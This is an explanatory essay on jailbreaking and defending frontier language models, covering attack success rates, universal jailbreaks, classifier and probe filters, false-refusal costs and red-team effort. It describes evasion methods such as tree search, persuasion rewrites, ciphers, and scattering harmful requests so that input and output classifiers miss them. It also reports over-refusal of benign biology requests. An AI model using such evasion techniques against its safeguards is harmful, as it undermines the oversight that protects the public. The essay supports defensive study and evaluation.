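Only the provider of a hosted model can steer its activations, and the provider also decides what goes at the end of the prompt, where SafeEnd's single refusal worked best. Releasing the weights removes both advantages, and an attacker can then fine-tune the model again after a repair such as one-shot restoration of refusal.

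The provider also has more information than an attacker. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), much of the company's internal red-teaming drew on the model's private reasoning and on internal safeguard policies. Customers can't see either, so when an attack fails, an outsider has to guess why, while OpenAI's testers can find out and adjust it. A provider that looks for weaknesses before release can therefore expect to find a given one with less effort than an attacker would need.

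### Who moves last

Most of the twelve defences that Nasr and colleagues broke with adapted attacks had originally reported attack success near zero.

The original figures may have been accurate, but they measured how well the defences stopped existing attacks, which a defence can do by recognising familiar wording. A test on fixed attacks can't distinguish such a defence from one that would also stop new attacks. It can show that a defence is bad, but a low attack success rate is only a minimum for what a determined attacker would achieve.

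A provider that hosts its model can respond to new jailbreaks, an option that the publisher of an open model does not have. OpenAI, for example, re-tests new models on jailbreaks from earlier testing periods and has a team that investigates new ones around the clock. But a fix may cover only the exact prompt that the provider saw. For *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) collected attacks from public sources and rewrote most of them, because they expected providers to have blocked the well-known versions but not the underlying techniques.

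### Repeated attempts

If an attack works 1% of the time and each try is independent, an attacker who tries 300 times has about a 95% chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of succeeding at least once. The average success rate doesn't show this, so in one of its tests OpenAI counts Astra as successful only if it avoids giving unsafe help on all n attempts.

Account limits reduce the number of tries an attacker gets. If the provider closes an account after 20 tries, the chance of success falls to 18%. The attacker then needs 15 accounts to get back to 95%, so the protection depends on how hard it is to open new ones. A provider can also make each further try less likely to work. OpenAI applies a stricter refusal policy to accounts it considers high-risk, and may send accounts that pass a risk threshold for review. These measures don't affect a downloaded model, which an attacker can query privately and without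 limit.

Real attempts aren't independent. A 1% average success rate could mean that one request in a hundred always works and the rest never do. Trying the same request 300 times would still give only a 1% chance of success. If half of all requests never worked and the other half worked 2% of the time, the chance would be about 50%.

Some evidence supports this kind of correlation. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), Nicola Franco of the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence ran an automated search of up to three rounds against recent Claude models. If every round had the same small chance of success, each would have produced about a third of the successes, but more than half of those against Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 came in the first round. Some requests evidently succeed early, while others keep failing after further attempts.

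Correlation can also help the attacker. A universal jailbreak works on most harmful requests in a subject area without being redesigned. Finding one may take thousands of attempts, but the attacker can then reuse it until the provider notices.

### The cost of a wrong refusal

An attacker loses little when an attempt fails, but a provider that wrongly refuses a request turns away a customer. Harmless requests also vastly outnumber harmful ones. Suppose that one request in 10,000 is harmful and the defence wrongly refuses 1% of harmless requests. Out of a million requests, 100 are harmful, and the provider refuses 9,999 harmless ones. That is about 100 harmless refusals for each harmful request, even if the defence catches every harmful one.

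Small changes in the rate therefore matter a great deal. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's first published safety classifiers refused 0.38% of ordinary traffic, while a newer version refused 0.05%. If nearly all of those refusals were mistakes, the same calculation gives 38 harmless requests refused per harmful request for the first version and 5 for the newer one.

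A provider can also apply its strictest defences only where harm is more likely. If one in 100 requests from a group of accounts is harmful, a defence that wrongly refuses 1% of harmless requests will refuse only about one harmless request for every harmful request the group sends. This is a good argument for OpenAI's stricter policy on high-risk accounts, provided that OpenAI identifies those accounts correctly.

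The trade-off persists in current models. SecureBio, an outside organisation, tested Astra on biology requests with its safeguards in place. Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also refused 4.7% of the benign ones, up from 1%. Those benign requests were about biology, so the rate doesn't apply to everyday traffic. OpenAI acknowledged in *Path to Astra* (2026) that its extra checks would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including defensive cybersecurity.

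### What a jailbreak costs the attacker

Attackers may face a different drawback, because a jailbroken model can give worse answers. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, a study done at Anthropic, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured this effect. They applied 28 jailbreaks to harmless multiple-choice questions from five biology benchmarks. For each jailbreak and benchmark, they tried ten ways of asking for the answer and kept the best score, as a careful attacker might.

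On average, the jailbreaks reduced Claude Haiku 4.5's benchmark performance by 33.1%, or 20.4 percentage points. Opus 4.6 at maximum reasoning lost 7.7%, or 7.1 points. Much of the difference came from the 19 jailbreaks that disguised text with ciphers, because the more capable models could decode ciphers that Haiku could not.

The loss also depended on the task. Across all the models, it averaged 21.8% on the benchmark that needed the most reasoning and 12.0% on the one that needed the least. In a preliminary test on an agent task, a version of Opus 4.6 without the usual refusals lost 40% under a subset of the jailbreaks. An attacker who wants a model to carry out a long project may therefore face a loss much larger than 7.7%.

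Zhu and colleagues advise developers not to count on this loss when they argue that a model is safe. That seems right, although the average is a rough guide to real attacks, because most of the 28 jailbreaks don't get past Anthropic's current classifiers and all the models came from one company. The loss under attacks that do get past the classifiers matters most, and Opus 4.6 lost only about 2% under the strongest of these.

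### Frontier models under attack in 2026

Franco tested Claude Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 on 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories. A reply counted as a success only if at least four of five judge models, each from a different company, rated it harmful.

All three models faced two kinds of attack. In tree search, an attacking model writes several versions of a request, keeps the promising ones and revises them after seeing the replies. In the persuasion attack, the attacking model rewrites the request once, using techniques such as an appeal to authority, and gets no feedback.

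| | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search | 8.5% | 5.0% | 8.8% |
| Persuasion | 3.0% | 0.4% | 7.6% |
| Both attacks combined | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
| Attempts that got any reply | 91.0% | 56.1% | 76.4% |
| Tree search, replies only | 10.1% | 9.7% | 12.1% |
| Persuasion, replies only | 3.1% | 0.7% | 9.5% |

The combined attack success rate halved between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, then tripled in Fable 5.1. Persuasion accounts for about two-thirds of that increase. Results also varied by subject. On child-safety requests, tree search succeeded about half as often against Fable 5.1 as against Fable 5. On cybersecurity requests, attacks succeeded 9.2% of the time against Opus 4.8 and about 1% of the time or less against Fable 5 and Fable 5.1.

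The comparison with Fable 5.1 is not quite fair, because Franco used a newer attacking model against it. Franco argues that a stronger attacker should have raised both success rates by a similar factor, but the rate for persuasion rose about eighteenfold and the rate for tree search less than twofold. However, an attacker that writes better might help persuasion more, since that attack gets only one try. Running the newer attacker against Fable 5 would settle this. The ranking also depends on how many judges' votes are required. If one or two out of five were enough, Opus 4.8 would be the least robust of the three.

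Franco concludes from the last two rows that the models differ much more in their resistance to persuasion than in their resistance to search. When Fable 5 replied at all, tree search broke it nearly as often as it broke Opus 4.8. Fable 5's lower overall rate is still meaningful, because giving no reply to a harmful request is a successful defence. It would be a poor defence if Fable 5 were equally silent on harmless requests, but this comparison included none.

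Fixed disguises, such as encodings and role-play templates, did far worse. They succeeded on at most 0.17% of nearly 47,000 attempts against each of the two models they were tested on. A developer who tested only these disguises would have missed almost all of the weakness that tree search found.

Timm and colleagues at the research organisation FAR.AI compared several companies' models in July 2026. They combined 67 known techniques into 1,000 random attacks and 500 chosen by an expert. All the attacks were fixed in advance, so none adapted to the model's replies. They counted an attack as universal if it succeeded on at least 75% of the requests in one of five areas, which covered cyberattacks and weapons capable of mass casualties.

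| Model | Universal, of 1,000 random | Universal, of 500 expert-chosen | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found |

The costs assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's tools, but the differences are still large enough to matter to anyone choosing a target. If one company stops an attacker, the attacker can go to another, so strong safeguards on one model do little for public safety if an equally useful model has weak ones.

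The zeros for Fable 5 are compatible with Franco's results, because Franco counted successes on single requests, included much milder subjects such as misinformation, and used adaptive attacks. A model can fail in hundreds of scattered cases without having a single weakness that works across a whole subject.

### Filters outside the model

A provider can back up the model's own refusals with one classifier that checks requests and another that checks replies. An attacker then has to get past the classifiers as well as make the model comply. If a jailbreak made the model comply 10% of the time and got past both classifiers 1% of the time, and the two were independent, it would work 0.1% of the time.

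In practice, the same disguise may fool both. OpenAI trains Astra's biology refusals separately from its classifiers to make their failures less alike.

Checking requests and replies separately also misses some attacks. Cunningham and colleagues found that attackers could scatter a harmful request through innocent text, or have the model disguise its answer, so that neither the request nor the reply looked harmful alone. They replaced the two classifiers with an exchange classifier, which reads the reply as the model writes it, together with the request.

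This worked better but took 50% more computation, so they added a cheap first check. In the final version, a linear probe watches every exchange. It calculates

p = σ(w·x + b)

where x is the model's activations from all layers, w and b are learned numbers, and σ turns the result into a probability of harm. If the score is high enough, a separate language model examines the exchange too, and the system combines the two scores. Only about 5.5% of traffic goes to this second stage.

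A probe is closely related to a steering vector, since w is also a direction in the activations. Steering changes the activations, while a probe only measures them. The probe adds almost no computation because the model has already calculated the activations. The probe and the separate classifier also tended to make different mistakes, so they caught more together than either did alone.

Red-teamers tried to get each system to answer eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A serious failure means that a single attack got the system to answer more than five of the questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

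| System | Relative computing cost | Serious failures per million attempts | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then exchange classifier | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then exchange classifier | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The saving in computation is clear, but the gain in security is less certain. The last system's failure rate is based on a single failure in about 198,000 attempts. If that system had failed at the oldest system's rate, the testers would have expected 3.7 failures, but would still have seen one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The fall from 0.38% also overstates the improvement in the refusal rate, because the older system in this comparison had a refusal rate of only 0.073%.

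When the model is an agent, a filter on replies can also act too late, because the agent may already have sent an email or deleted a file by the time the filter checks its final message. Mia and colleagues found that a defence could block the unsafe final answer while the agent's planning, memory or use of tools remained unsafe.

### How much effort it takes to get through

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) regularly attacks companies' safeguards to measure their strength. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart. According to the government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the time needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours. AISI still found a way past the safeguards of every system it tested.

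The head of AISI's red team attributes the improvement to companies' investment in classifiers and additional training, not to more capable models. That investment is narrow in the harms it covers. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, the same speaker said one model took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse but about ten minutes for other kinds of harm.

In spring 2026, experts still typically needed several hours to find a jailbreak. AISI's experts found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards that worked on every malicious request OpenAI had supplied, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. In what may be the same test, the team took about six hours to get hacking advice from OpenAI's newest chatbot, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). A month or two later,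 Timm and colleagues tried 1,500 fixed attacks on GPT-5.5 and found no universal jailbreak. This may be because OpenAI had fixed the weakness by then, or because skilled people who adapt their attacks find weaknesses that a fixed set misses.

Anthropic's classifiers lasted longer against the people it paid to attack them. Red-teamers spent about 1,736 hours on the version with the probe. The one serious failure took 30 hours to find, and nobody found an attack that got the model to answer all eight questions at the required level of detail. The paid testers had also found no such attack on the previous version, but outside experts later did, with substantial effort and automated tools. Whether testers find such an attack therefore depends heavily on who they are.

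OpenAI reported in September 2026 that four private red-teaming organisations had found no qualifying jailbreak for Astra, although they could see which layer of the safeguards had blocked each attempt. A qualifying jailbreak had to unlock forbidden behaviour without badly damaging the model's abilities. OpenAI's own automated searches did find new jailbreaks that produced help with developing software exploits, and the company says it has added protections against them. One part of that work used about 200,000 GPU-hours, not counting the computation for the attacking models. Few attackers could use that much computation, but they would need to find only one weakness that OpenAI missed.

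Hours of human work may also become a less useful measure as attackers automate. Zhu and colleagues ran an automated search against Anthropic's deployed classifiers, and the resulting attack evaded them on 92% to 100% of 25 harmful biology requests, depending on the model.
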